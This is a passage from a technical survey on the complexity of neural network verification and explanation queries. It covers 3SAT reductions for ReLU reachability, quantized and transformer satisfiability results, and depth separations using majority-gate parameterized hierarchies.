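The query has no input conditions. It asks whether some real input gives y = 2 and z₁ = z₂ = z₃ = 0.

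| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | c₁ | c₂ | y | Each zᵢ | Meets the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No, the first clause is false |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No, the second clause is false |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −½ | No, the inputs are not truth values |

The last row is the input that defeated the 2017 reduction. The clause gadgets still accept it, but the bool gadgets now reject it.

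The same argument works for any formula. A satisfying assignment, written with zeros and ones, meets all the conditions. Conversely, the conditions on zᵢ force every input to be 0 or 1, and the condition on y then makes every clause true. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network needs 2n + m ReLU neurons and always has three hidden layers.

Some neurons in this network use the identity function instead of ReLU. Since s = max(0, s) − max(0, −s), two ReLU neurons can replace any hidden identity neuron, so reachability is also hard for networks whose hidden neurons are all ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) uses the same trick in an example network that computes the maximum of two numbers as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

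### One hidden layer and one output

This reduction already rules out an efficient algorithm for networks with three hidden layers, unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange then reduce the network to one hidden layer and a single output. They merge each "not" into the clause that uses it and add up everything else in the output neuron. For the example, the result is

y = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

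Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU neurons, max(0, ½ − xᵢ) and max(0, xᵢ − ½), each with output weight 1. The last two terms are clause neurons with output weight −1, so the network has eight hidden neurons. The second clause neuron has bias −1 because its input, 1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − (1 − x₃), simplifies to x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.

The query is whether y can equal n/2, which is 3/2 here, when each input is in [0, 1]. Each absolute value is at most ½ and equals ½ only when its input is 0 or 1. Each clause neuron lowers y unless its output is 0, and on inputs from {0, 1} its output is 0 exactly when the clause is true. So y can reach n/2 only at a satisfying assignment. The input (0, 1, 0) gives 3/2, the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) give ½, and (½, ½, ½) gives 0.

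The input limits matter more here than in the first construction. Without them, an input far from ½ could make its absolute-value term large enough to compensate for a false clause.

An algorithm that only had to distinguish a maximum of n/2 from a maximum of at most n/2 − 1 would still solve 3SAT. Suppose the three variables in each clause are different and the formula is unsatisfiable. Round any input to the nearest truth values, and let tᵢ be the distance that xᵢ moves. The rounded input violates some clause. If T is the sum of the distances for the variables in that clause, the absolute values fall at least T short of their maximum, and the clause neuron subtracts max(0, 1 − T). Together these put y at least 1 below n/2.

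The number of inputs and the width still grow with the formula, but depth and output dimension do not. Verification is therefore hard in general even for shallow networks with a single output. One hidden layer is the smallest depth at which this hardness can arise, because a network with no hidden layers and an identity output is a linear function. Reachability with real inputs is then a single linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

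The reduction also works with an ordinary kind of query. As Bournez and colleagues note, a standard robustness check asks whether any input in a box around a data point leads to a wrong decision. The box [0, 1]ⁿ is centred on the point whose coordinates are all ½, so asking whether y can reach n/2 is a query of this form.

### ReLU neurons with one input

In the network above, each clause neuron combines three features before it applies ReLU. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability remains NP-hard even without such mixing, when every ReLU neuron has at most one non-zero input weight.

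They keep the bool gadgets, whose ReLU neurons each read one feature, and move the clauses into the output conditions. For the example, the query asks for

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- (1 − x₁) + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1
- |xᵢ − ½| − ½ = 0, for i = 1, 2, 3

The left-hand side of each condition is a separate output, and one hidden layer is enough to compute them. The first two conditions count the true literals in each clause, and the others force the inputs to be 0 or 1. This is 0-1 integer programming, with ReLU neurons enforcing the restriction to whole numbers.

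The 2021 version uses a separate output for each bool gadget, as here. The 2022 version adds the gadgets' values and requires the sum to be 0, but it doesn't restrict the inputs, so nonzero values can cancel. For example, x = ½ gives −½ and x = 3/2 gives ½. Restricting every input to [0, 1] repairs this version, because no gadget's value can then be positive.

In this reduction, the numbers of inputs, ReLU neurons and outputs grow. With one hidden layer, the number of outputs has to grow. If such a network had a single output, each ReLU neuron had one input, and each input had its own interval, the output would be a sum of functions of one input each. An algorithm could find the minimum and maximum of each function separately and add them up, and by continuity the output would take every value in between. Restricting the network only to one output, or only to ReLU neurons with one input,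 leaves the problem hard, but both restrictions together make it easy at this depth.

The restriction on ReLU neurons does little to limit deeper networks that have identity neurons, because an identity neuron can add several features and pass the sum to a ReLU neuron as its only input. Sälzer and Lange therefore also consider networks without identity neurons in which every neuron has at most two non-zero inputs. They replace the or gadget with max(0, 1 − max(0, max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) − x₃)), which adds at most two values at a time, and again prove NP-hardness.

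### Three values for all weights and biases

Sälzer and Lange prove that, for any two positive rational numbers c and d, reachability is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. This addresses the possible objection that the constructions so far use particular constants, such as −1, ½ and 1, that trained networks are unlikely to contain exactly.

The number 1/c now represents true, and −d/c² represents false. With the values −3, 0 and ½, for example, true is 1/3 and false is −1/18. Each variable Xᵢ has two network inputs, xᵢ and x̄ᵢ, and the query requires x̄ᵢ to be the negative of xᵢ. The next table gives each gadget's general formula beside the case c = d = 1. In the table, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the literals in a clause.

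| Purpose | General formula | With c = d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Force x to be true or false (output must be 0) | d − c·max(0, −cx) − c·max(0, dx) | 1 − max(0, −x) − max(0, x) |
| Force x̄ = −x (output must be 0) | −cx − cx̄ | −x − x̄ |
| Literal X | −c·(d − c·max(0, −cx)) | max(0, −x) − 1 |
| Literal not X | −c·max(0, c²x̄) | −max(0, x̄) |
| Clause, for c ≥ 1 | dc⁴ − c·max(0, dc² + c²(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)) | 1 − max(0, 1 + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃) |

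A true literal has the value −cd and a false one has the value 0. If c < 1, the clause gadget uses dc⁴ instead of dc² inside the maximum. These clause formulas follow the 2021 paper because the ones printed in 2022 lack the required property.

Constants such as dc⁴ are not among the permitted values, so the network has to produce them. It starts with the bias d and passes it through identity neurons with weight −c. After two steps the value is dc², and after four it is dc⁴. Two steps also turn an input weight of −c into c².

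For c = d = 1, true is 1 and false is −1. In the example formula, the assignment "false, true, false" becomes x = (−1, 1, −1). The literals in the first clause have the values 0, −1 and 0, so its gadget outputs 1 − max(0, 0) = 1. All three literals in the second clause have the value −1, so its gadget outputs 1 − max(0, −2) = 1. The network multiplies the sum of these outputs by d, which gives 2. If all variables are false, the first clause's gadget outputs 0 and the sum is 1.

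The network always has six hidden layers, and its weights are always −c, 0 or d. Only the numbers of neurons, inputs and outputs grow. Exact verification therefore remains hard even when few weight values are permitted, as in heavily quantized networks. It is also hard for any larger set of weights that contains −c, 0 and d, because that set permits all the same networks. The restriction does not apply to the numbers in the query's inequalities, and the required final output, m·d²c⁴, increases with the number of clauses.

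Verification is hard even without zero weights, with every weight and bias either −c or c, if the input conditions may link different inputs. If the query requires x̄ = −x, giving both inputs the weight c cancels them out, as if both weights were 0. In later layers, each neuron can be duplicated and the two copies given opposite weights so that they cancel.

### What still grows

| Reduction, for n variables and m clauses | Inputs | Hidden layers | ReLU neurons | Outputs |
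|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired 3SAT reduction | n | 3 | 2n + m | n + 1 |
| One hidden layer, one output | n | 1 | 2n + m | 1 |
| ReLU neurons with one input | n | 1 | 2n | n + m |
| Three weight values | 2n | 6 | 4n + m | 2n + 1 |

All four networks become wider as the formula grows. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe that such reductions, which use a neuron for each variable, cannot show whether verification is hard when width is fixed. They prove that it is NP-complete at width four if depth can grow, even with a single input between 0 and 1. At width one, verification takes polynomial time because the network computes a monotone function with polynomially many linear pieces.

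*Iterated Narrow Networks* explains how a narrow network can store many truth values as the base-4 digits of a single number. The digit 1 stands for false and 3 for true, so "false, true, false" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The gap between 1 and 3 lets a continuous function read the leading digit. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits and encode no assignment, the same problem that ½ caused in the 2017 reduction. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm use one of the network's four coordinates to flag invalid digits as the computation reads them.

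If depth and width are both fixed, listing on/off patterns makes the query easy again.

### Why constant values matter

The reduction to one hidden layer turns every formula into a network with one output, weights of −1, 0 and 1, and biases between −2 and 1. Reachability is therefore NP-hard even when depth, output dimension, largest weight and largest bias are all constant.

W[1]-hardness for these parameters would be a weaker result, because it would still allow an XP algorithm, such as the one for sufficient circuits of a fixed size. Suppose k is the sum of the four quantities, using the absolute values of weights and biases, and N is the encoding size. In the reduction, k is at most 5, so even an algorithm that takes Nᵏ steps would solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

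Ruling out FPT algorithms in this way also requires only P ≠ NP, a weaker assumption than FPT ≠ W[1]. If P were equal to NP, every problem in W[1] would be fixed-parameter tractable, so FPT ≠ W[1] implies P ≠ NP. The converse is not known to hold.

These theorems do not rule out algorithms that are efficient when some quantity that grows in the reductions is small. Verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, and in 2021 Sälzer and Lange left open whether bounding other parameters, such as the number of input dimensions, could also help. Bounding the number of inputs alone does not help unless P = NP, since Bournez and colleagues' hardness result at width four needs only a single input.

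## Weight size and numerical precision

Small weights make some queries easy, but not verification, since reachability stays NP-hard with only three weight values. "Small" can refer to three different bounds. A bound on *magnitude* limits the absolute value of each weight. A bound on *digits* limits the number of bits needed to write each weight. A bound on *arithmetic* limits the number of bits for every value in the computation, including the inputs and the sums inside neurons, so the network has to round or cut off any result that does not fit.

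An integer between −W and W can be written with about log₂ W bits and a sign, so a bound on the magnitude of integer weights also bounds their length in bits. Fractional weights within the same bound can be arbitrarily long, because infinitely many fractions lie between 0 and 1. The weight 1/1,000,003, for example, takes about 20 bits. Even if the weights are short, the values computed from them can be long. In exact arithmetic, each layer of a network with 8-bit weights can make the values about 8 bits longer, so 50 hidden layers can produce values about 400 bits long.

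### Rescaling the weights

For ReLU classifiers with rational weights, a limit on magnitude alone does not change the complexity of verification or explanation. For every positive number c, max(0, c·s) = c·max(0, s), so multiplying all weights and biases of the first hidden layer by c also multiplies its outputs by c. If we then multiply the second layer's weights by c, its weighted sums change by a factor of c², so we must multiply its biases by c². In general, we multiply the weights in layer i by c and the biases by cⁱ. The final sum changes only by a positive factor, so it keeps its sign and the step function gives the same output.

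With c = 1/10, the network h = max(0, 6x₁ − 4x₂ + 2), z = 10h − 30 becomes h′ = max(0, 0.6x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.2), z′ = h′ − 0.3. No weight or bias in the new network exceeds 1 in absolute value, and z′ = z/100 on every input. For example, the input (1, 0) gives z = 50 and z′ = 0.5, and (0, 1) gives z = −30 and z′ = −0.3.

The same scaling works for any network. Let M be a number that is at least 1 and at least as large as every weight and bias in absolute value. Choosing c = 1/M brings all weights and biases into the range from −1 to 1. Each weight's encoding grows by at most the number of digits in M, and the encoding of a bias in layer i grows by at most i times that number, so the total encoding size grows only polynomially.

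Rescaling doesn't change the answers to the minimum change required, sufficient reason and counting completions queries. It doesn't change the answers to queries about sufficient circuits either, because deleting the same neurons from the original and rescaled networks leaves their final sums in the same ratio. For reachability, we also have to rescale the numbers in the output conditions.

A fixed-parameter algorithm with weight magnitude as its only parameter would therefore solve every instance in polynomial time, since it could first rescale all weights to at most 1. "Largest weight" is a meaningful parameter only if the weights are integers or have a limited number of digits. The argument also depends on exact arithmetic and on ReLU, since a sigmoid, for example, does not scale in this way.

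### Counting with a table of sums

The complexity of counting completions for a perceptron depends on the number of digits in its weights. Barceló and colleagues prove this query #P-complete by a reduction from *knapsack counting*. Given n items with natural-number weights s₁, …, sₙ and a capacity k, knapsack counting is the problem of counting the sets of items with a total weight of at most k. The reduction builds a perceptron with weights s₁, …, sₙ and bias −(k + 1), which outputs 1 exactly when the chosen items weigh more than k. The number of knapsack solutions is therefore 2ⁿ minus the number of inputs with output 1.

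Knapsack counting is hard because it can be used to count the sets with a total of *exactly* k, a problem known to be #P-complete. The number of such sets is the count for capacity k minus the count for capacity k − 1.

For a perceptron with weights 2, 3 and 4 and threshold 5 (a bias of −5), we can use a table to count the inputs. Each entry is the number of ways to reach a given sum with the features considered so far.

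| Features considered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A feature of weight w can be 0, which leaves the sum unchanged, or 1, which raises it by w. Each new entry is the sum of the entry directly above it and the entry w columns to the left of that one. In the last row, the entries in columns 5 to 9 add up to 4, so 4 of the 8 inputs pass. The corresponding knapsack problem has capacity 4 and also has 4 solutions, with totals 0, 2, 3 and 4.

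In this example every sum occurs at most once, so the table saves no work. It saves work when many inputs share a sum. With 100 features of weight 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs but only 101 possible sums. In general, n features with integer weights between 0 and W need at most nW + 1 columns. To handle a negative weight, the algorithm replaces its feature x with 1 − x and adjusts the threshold.

The running time is polynomial in the values of the weights, so the algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial*. Equivalently, it runs in polynomial time if the input gives numbers in unary, with 5 written as five strokes.

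With 100-bit weights, the table is too large to be practical. For three such weights it has more than 10³⁰ columns, although an algorithm could simply list the eight inputs. For 100 features with 100-bit weights, there are about 10³⁰ inputs and the table can have about 10³² columns, so neither method is practical, even though the weights take up only 10,000 bits. Leaving out the empty columns doesn't help in the worst case, because if the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every input has a different sum.

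For integer weights, then, counting completions for perceptrons is fixed-parameter tractable with the largest weight as the parameter. The result is nontrivial because the number of inputs can still grow without limit. The table also stays polynomial in size if the number of digits in each weight grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Barceló and colleagues impose a similar limit in their theorem on depth. The other perceptron queries are in P however many digits the weights have.

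### Why small integers do not help MLPs

For MLPs, counting completions remains #P-complete even when all weights and biases are written in unary. Barceló and colleagues' translation of Boolean formulas into MLPs needs only the weights −1, 0, 1 and 2. No bias is larger in absolute value than the number of inputs to its gate, so even in unary the network is only polynomially larger than the formula. Counting the inputs on which the network outputs 1 is then the same as counting the formula's satisfying assignments, which is #P-complete.

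The table fails because one sum no longer determines the output. With r neurons in the first hidden layer, an algorithm would need to record all r weighted sums together. If there are n features and the weights are integers between −W and W, there can be (2nW + 1)ʳ combinations. This number is polynomial for each fixed r, but it is about 10²³ for ten neurons with 100 features and weights of −1, 0 and 1.

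Perceptrons and MLPs also differ in how well an algorithm can approximate the count. A *fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme* (FPRAS) takes an error bound ε and returns, with high probability, a number within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count. It runs in time polynomial in the encoding size and 1/ε. Barceló and colleagues show that perceptrons have such a scheme, even without randomness, and that MLPs have none under standard assumptions.

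For MLPs, approximating the count is hard because it requires distinguishing a count of zero from a positive one. An estimate within a factor of 1 ± ε is 0 exactly when the true count is 0, so an FPRAS could decide, with high probability, whether a formula has any satisfying assignment, an NP-complete problem. For a perceptron, checking whether the count is zero is as easy as checking a sufficient reason.

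The approximation for perceptrons requires some care with the knapsack translation. Estimating the number of inputs that fail and subtracting it from the total can give a worthless estimate of the number that pass. If only 10 of about a million inputs pass, a 1% error in the number that fail is about 10,000. Counting by the items left out of the knapsack avoids this problem. In the example, the weights add up to 9, so an input passes exactly when the features set to 0 have a total weight of at most 4. The number of passing inputs is therefore a knapsack count, and approximating it directly keeps the relative accuracy.

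One known method for knapsack counting reverses the roles of sums and counts in the table. For each number k, it stores the smallest capacity that allows at least k solutions. Because the answer may be off by a small factor, it keeps only values of k that are powers of a number slightly above 1. For 100 features and an error of 10%, the table needs about 70,000 columns, and longer weights make the entries longer without adding columns.

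Random sampling can still estimate the proportion of completions for which an MLP outputs 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random completions are enough to estimate this proportion to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, for any number of features. But a sample of that size cannot distinguish a proportion of zero from one in a billion.

### Networks that round

So far, all computations have been exact. In practice, engineers often *quantize* a trained network, meaning they run it with low-precision numbers to save memory and time. In the quantized networks described by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, a neuron computes its weighted sum, divides it by a power of two and rounds down. It then replaces negative results with 0 and results above a maximum with that maximum.

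Rounding can change the answer to a query. Dividing the weights and bias of the perceptron above by 5 gives weights 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and bias −1, and in exact arithmetic the same 4 inputs pass. But if the hardware rounds to the nearest multiple of ½, the weights become ½, ½ and 1. The input (0, 0, 1) now reaches the threshold, so 5 of the 8 inputs pass. Henzinger and colleagues cite a more serious case, in which Jia and Rinard constructed inputs that a network's floating-point version misclassified, even though a verifier had proved its idealized version robust.

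Fixed-width arithmetic makes the set of possible inputs finite. As with Boolean inputs, this makes the query decidable but not easy. There are even more inputs than in the Boolean case, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ for a 28-by-28 image with 8 bits per pixel.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) that reachability with linear inequalities remains NP-complete for a network that is already quantized. Membership in NP is simpler to prove than for real inputs, because the input itself is a valid certificate. Its m features of b bits each take only m·b bits, so the gap in the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues does not arise.

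To prove hardness, Alsmann and colleagues reuse the reduction from 3SAT, whose constants any reasonable arithmetic can represent exactly. One neuron in the reduction adds up the values of all n clauses, so their proof requires about log₂ n bits for whole numbers. This requirement disappears if a tree of two-input gates max(0, a + b − 1) combines the clauses instead, because every sum then stays between −2 and 2. Eight-bit integers are then enough for formulas of any length, though the network needs more layers. Exact verification is therefore NP-hard even for 8-bit networks, provided that the numbers of inputs, neurons and layers can grow.

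Quantization also prevents verifiers from reducing the problem to a linear program by fixing which ReLUs are on or off, because a quantized ReLU has a separate flat piece for each value it can output. Henzinger and colleagues instead translate the whole computation into logical constraints on bits and simplify these before passing them to a solver. They tested this method on a 6-bit digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 52,650 parameters. When each pixel could change by at most one step, the method settled all 99 robustness queries. With changes of up to four steps, it settled about 56%, while the best earlier method settled 1%.

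### Where the PSPACE result comes from

Henzinger and colleagues' better-known result is that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It includes NP, and theorists believe it is much larger. If they are right, verifying quantized networks would be harder than verifying networks with real numbers, which Henzinger and colleagues suggest partly explains why tools for quantized networks handle only smaller networks. But the theorem depends on two features of the problem that typical verification tasks lack.

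One is the language for output conditions. The theorem uses *bit-vector formulas* instead of linear inequalities. These formulas apply "and", "or" and "not" to all bits of a number at once and test whether the results are equal. The other is the bit-width of the neurons. The instance states this width as a binary number, so a width of 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits to write, although each neuron then holds about 10³⁰ bits.

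The reduction starts from formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every a there is a b such that exactly one of a and b is 1". Each bit position stands for one case of the "for every" variables. Here a can be 0 or 1, so the neurons are two bits wide. The network produces the constant 01 for a, and the input supplies any two bits for b. The output condition requires exactly one of a and b to be 1 in each position, and b = 10 satisfies it. In "there is a b such that for every a, exactly one of them is 1", b must not depend on a. The network therefore copies one input bit into both positions, so b is 00 or 11. Neither value satisfies the output condition, which is correct because the statement is false.

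With k "for every" variables, the neurons need 2ᵏ bits, although the number of neurons stays polynomial, the weights are −1, 0 and 1, and all biases are 0. Because the bit width must grow with k, the theorem does not apply to networks with 8-bit or 32-bit numbers.

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the networks, since bit-vector formulas of this kind are only NP-complete by themselves. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language. Their own results suggest that it takes both the language and a width stated in binary:

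| Form of the problem | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width stated in binary, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width stated in binary, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width stated in binary, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

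In the first row, the instance contains all weights written in the chosen format, so the bit width cannot be exponential in the encoding size. In the other rows, the instance consists of a network with rational weights and a separate number for the bit width. The NP-completeness proof for these rows is short and leaves some doubt. It assumes that rounding the weights takes polynomial time, but 1/3 written out to 2ᵏ binary places has 2ᵏ digits. It also uses a theorem about exact linear programs to bound the number of digits in a solution, although rounding is not linear.

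The PSPACE algorithm for fixed-point numbers works through all values from the last bit to the first, as in column addition, and stores only the carries, its position and its guesses about rounding and active neurons. Floating-point numbers make this harder because adding two of them requires shifting one until their exponents match. The shift can be exponentially long, and the algorithm would have to store all the bits in between. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether the general floating-point case is harder than PSPACE.

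### Inputs of any length

An MLP has a fixed number of inputs, so at low precision it has only finitely many possible inputs. A transformer can read sequences of any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs even if every number in the network has 8 bits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one sequence. An encoder turns each symbol and its position into a vector. In each layer, an *attention* mechanism then updates every vector using a weighted average of the vectors at all positions.

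Without a limit on precision, this problem is undecidable. The proof uses a tiling problem, in which tiles fill rows of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and rules determine which tiles may be neighbours. No algorithm can decide whether a valid arrangement with a given first and last tile exists. The sequence lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder checks the rules. For example, the fifth tile is the second one in row 3, and the tile below it is number 5 + 3 = 8. Four encoder layers are enough for these calculations, but the position numbers grow with the sequence. The problem remains undecidable even with only about log n bits of precision for a sequence of length n, because that is enough to write the number n.

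With a fixed number of bits, the encoder can no longer distinguish arbitrarily many positions. Sälzer and colleagues first consider encoders whose position signal repeats after p steps. They show that any very long accepted sequence contains a part that can be cut out without changing the output. An encoder that accepts anything therefore accepts some sequence of at most exponential length, so deciding whether it accepts anything is in NEXP. The instance size here includes the values of the bit-width and p, not just their numbers of digits.

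For arbitrary position signals, the fixed-width problem is still decidable, but it is NEXP-hard. The hardness and undecidability proofs use "hardmax" attention, which averages only over the positions with the highest score. Sälzer and colleagues do not know whether these results also hold for softmax, the smoother function that real transformers normally use.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, find an even higher complexity for another kind of transformer. Each attention head in their model selects a single position, and a mask can restrict the choice to earlier or later positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one sequence is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. This holds even with a constant number of bits per value, if the order of operations is fixed. The result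 rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

The hardness comes from transformers that check a very long computation written out in the input. For a transformer of size polynomial in N, the shortest accepted sequence can be about 2^(2ᴺ) long. This is compatible with the exponential limit that Sälzer and colleagues prove, because their encoders have no masks and get information about order only from a positional encoding that repeats. A mask gives information about order at any distance, even in low precision.

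Other architectures fall in between. State space models read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) shows that for those with diagonal update matrices, the same question is PSPACE-complete at every constant bit width of at least 6. With a constant bit width, the state takes only polynomially many bits, so an algorithm can guess the sequence symbol by symbol and store only the current state. If the instance gives the bit width in binary, the state can be exponentially long, and it is open whether the problem becomes EXPSPACE-hard. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) gives the same classification for quantized networks that take graphs as input.

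| Quantized model | What can still grow | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, linear inequalities | Inputs, neurons, layers | NP-complete |
| Diagonal state space model | Sequence length, size of the model | PSPACE-complete |
| Encoder with a repeating position signal | Sequence length, size of the model, bit-width | In NEXP |
| Transformer with masks, one selected position per head | Sequence length, size of the model | EXPSPACE-complete |

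Deployed transformers have a maximum input length, which makes the problem easier to classify. Sälzer and colleagues show that deciding whether an encoder accepts some sequence of at most n symbols is NP-complete if the instance states n in unary and NEXP-complete if it states n in binary. The unary version suits a system whose users can supply inputs of the full length, since an accepted input is then a short certificate. With 50,000 possible symbols and a maximum length of 1,000, an exhaustive search for such an input would cover about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences.

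## Depth and width in explanation queries

Ordinary complexity classes do not show that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones. A network with one hidden layer can evaluate any 3SAT formula, which is enough to make minimum change required NP-complete, checking a sufficient reason coNP-complete and counting completions #P-complete. These queries stay in the same classes at every depth, so adding layers cannot move them into a higher one. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for MLPs hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

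To find a difference between shallow and deep networks, they used parameterized complexity. They studied the minimum change required query, with the number k of features that may change as the parameter, and looked for complexity classes that rise with depth.

### Circuits of majority gates

The classes W[t] are defined using circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates, which don't match neurons well. A neuron with a step function outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, so it works like a vote. A single large "and" or "or" gate cannot easily simulate a vote, as *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014) points out for problems about elections.

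Fellows, Hermelin and colleagues (2008), in *A purely democratic characterization of W[1]*, had defined a second hierarchy using only majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Barceló and colleagues write its classes as W(Maj)[t]. The definition otherwise matches that of W[t], so each path may contain at most t *large* gates, those of unbounded fan-in, and an assignment must have exactly k ones.

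The W and W(Maj) hierarchies have the same first level, W(Maj)[1] = W[1], and Fellows and colleagues also proved that every W[t] is contained in W(Maj)[t]. *W-Hierarchies Defined by Symmetric Gates* (Fellows, Flum and colleagues, 2008) constructs such a hierarchy for any finite set of gate types, including gates that test whether their inputs are not all equal.

### Five hidden layers and 35

Barceló and colleagues prove that the minimum change required query is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7] when the network has 3t + 2 hidden layers (3t + 3 layers in the paper's count) and its weights have few digits.

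With t = 1, the query for networks with 5 hidden layers (6 layers in the paper's count) belongs to W(Maj)[10]. With t = 11, the query for networks with 35 hidden layers (36 in the paper's count) is W(Maj)[11]-hard. If W(Maj)[10] is strictly smaller than W(Maj)[11], the query is harder for 35 hidden layers than for 5.

The same calculation works for every t. For networks with 3t + 2 hidden layers, the query is in W(Maj)[3t + 7], and the next level, W(Maj)[3t + 8], is reached at 3(3t + 8) + 2 = 9t + 26 hidden layers. In the paper's count, this separates 3t + 3 layers from 9t + 27. The membership proof works for any number h of hidden layers and puts the query in W(Maj)[h + 5]. This separates h hidden layers from 3h + 20, for example 1 from 23.

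The factor of three comes from the hardness proof, which starts from a majority circuit with at most t large gates on each path. A path can pass through at most t + 1 clusters of small gates before, between and after the large ones. Each cluster reads a constant number of values, so the proof can replace it with an "or" of several "ands", which is two levels deep. The proof also adds one output gate, so the resulting circuit has t + 2(t + 1) + 1 = 3t + 3 levels.

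The new "and" and "or" gates must also be majority gates. An "or" of n values becomes a majority gate with n extra connections to an input that must be 1, so a single 1 among the n values gives it a majority. An "and" gets extra connections to dummy inputs instead, and the limit of k ones keeps the dummy inputs from making up for a missing 1.

Each level then becomes one layer of the network. If s of a gate's n inputs are 1, two ReLU neurons compute its output as

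max(0, s − ⌊n/2⌋) − max(0, s − ⌊n/2⌋ − 1).

For n = 5, this is 0 when s = 2, and 1 when s = 3 (1 − 0) or s = 5 (3 − 2). The output neuron applies a step function, so it needs no such pair. Changing an input of a majority circuit from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0, so any satisfying assignment with fewer than k ones can be extended to one with exactly k. The "at most k" in the query is therefore equivalent to "exactly k".

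The membership proof translates in the opposite direction and adds four levels of large gates to the network's h + 1 layers. These added levels mark which features have changed, check how many have changed, turn weighted votes into plain majorities and supply negated inputs.

### Why the weights must be short

The theorem limits each weight and bias to O(log N) decimal digits, where N is the number of neurons including the inputs. The membership proof relies on this limit to replace ReLU neurons, which can output many different values, with step neurons, which output only 0 or 1. Hardness holds even without the limit, because the networks in that proof contain only small integers.

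Multiplying the weights of the neuron max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂) by 10 gives max(0, 3x₁ + 2x₂), whose value on Boolean inputs is a whole number from 0 to 5. Five step neurons can replace it, where the k-th outputs 1 if the sum 3x₁ + 2x₂ is at least k. If the sum is 3, for example, the first three output 1. The next layer gives each of the five the original neuron's output weight, so it receives the same total as before.

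The number of copies grows with the largest value a neuron can take. Barceló and colleagues use

S = ((D + 1) · C · L)^ℓ

copies of each neuron, where D is the width, C is the largest weight or bias in absolute value, L is the common denominator and ℓ is the number of weight matrices. With at most c·log₁₀ N digits on either side of the decimal point, C and L are at most about Nᶜ. For constant ℓ, the number of copies is then polynomial in N. If a weight can have N digits, C can be about 10ᴺ and the translation takes exponential time. The proof breaks at this step. The exponent ℓ also explains why it can compare only fixed depths, since S can grow exponentially with the number of layers even when the weights are small.

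The translation is polynomial but impractical, so it is useful only for placing the query in a complexity class. With width 100, 5 hidden layers, and weights of at most 10 with two decimal places, S is about 10³⁰.

The digit limit is mild for networks in use, since weights stored in a fixed number format keep the same number of digits as the networks grow. The separation may also hold without the limit. Majority circuits of constant depth can add long lists of long binary numbers, so some fixed number of majority levels could replace each ReLU layer even when its weights are long. At each fixed depth, the query would then still belong to some level of the hierarchy, but a higher one, and the separation would require a larger difference in depth.

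### What the separation leaves open

The theorem does not compare networks with 5 hidden layers to networks with 6 to 34. It also assumes that levels of the hierarchy differ. This assumption is unproved and, like FPT ≠ W[1], implies P ≠ NP.

Separating 5 hidden layers from 35 requires only that levels 10 and 11 differ. If those levels were equal but some higher level s were larger, 5 hidden layers would still be separated from 3s + 2. It is less clear how the majority hierarchy relates to the ordinary one. *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* listed this as an open question in 2014, along with finding accessible complete problems for the majority classes.

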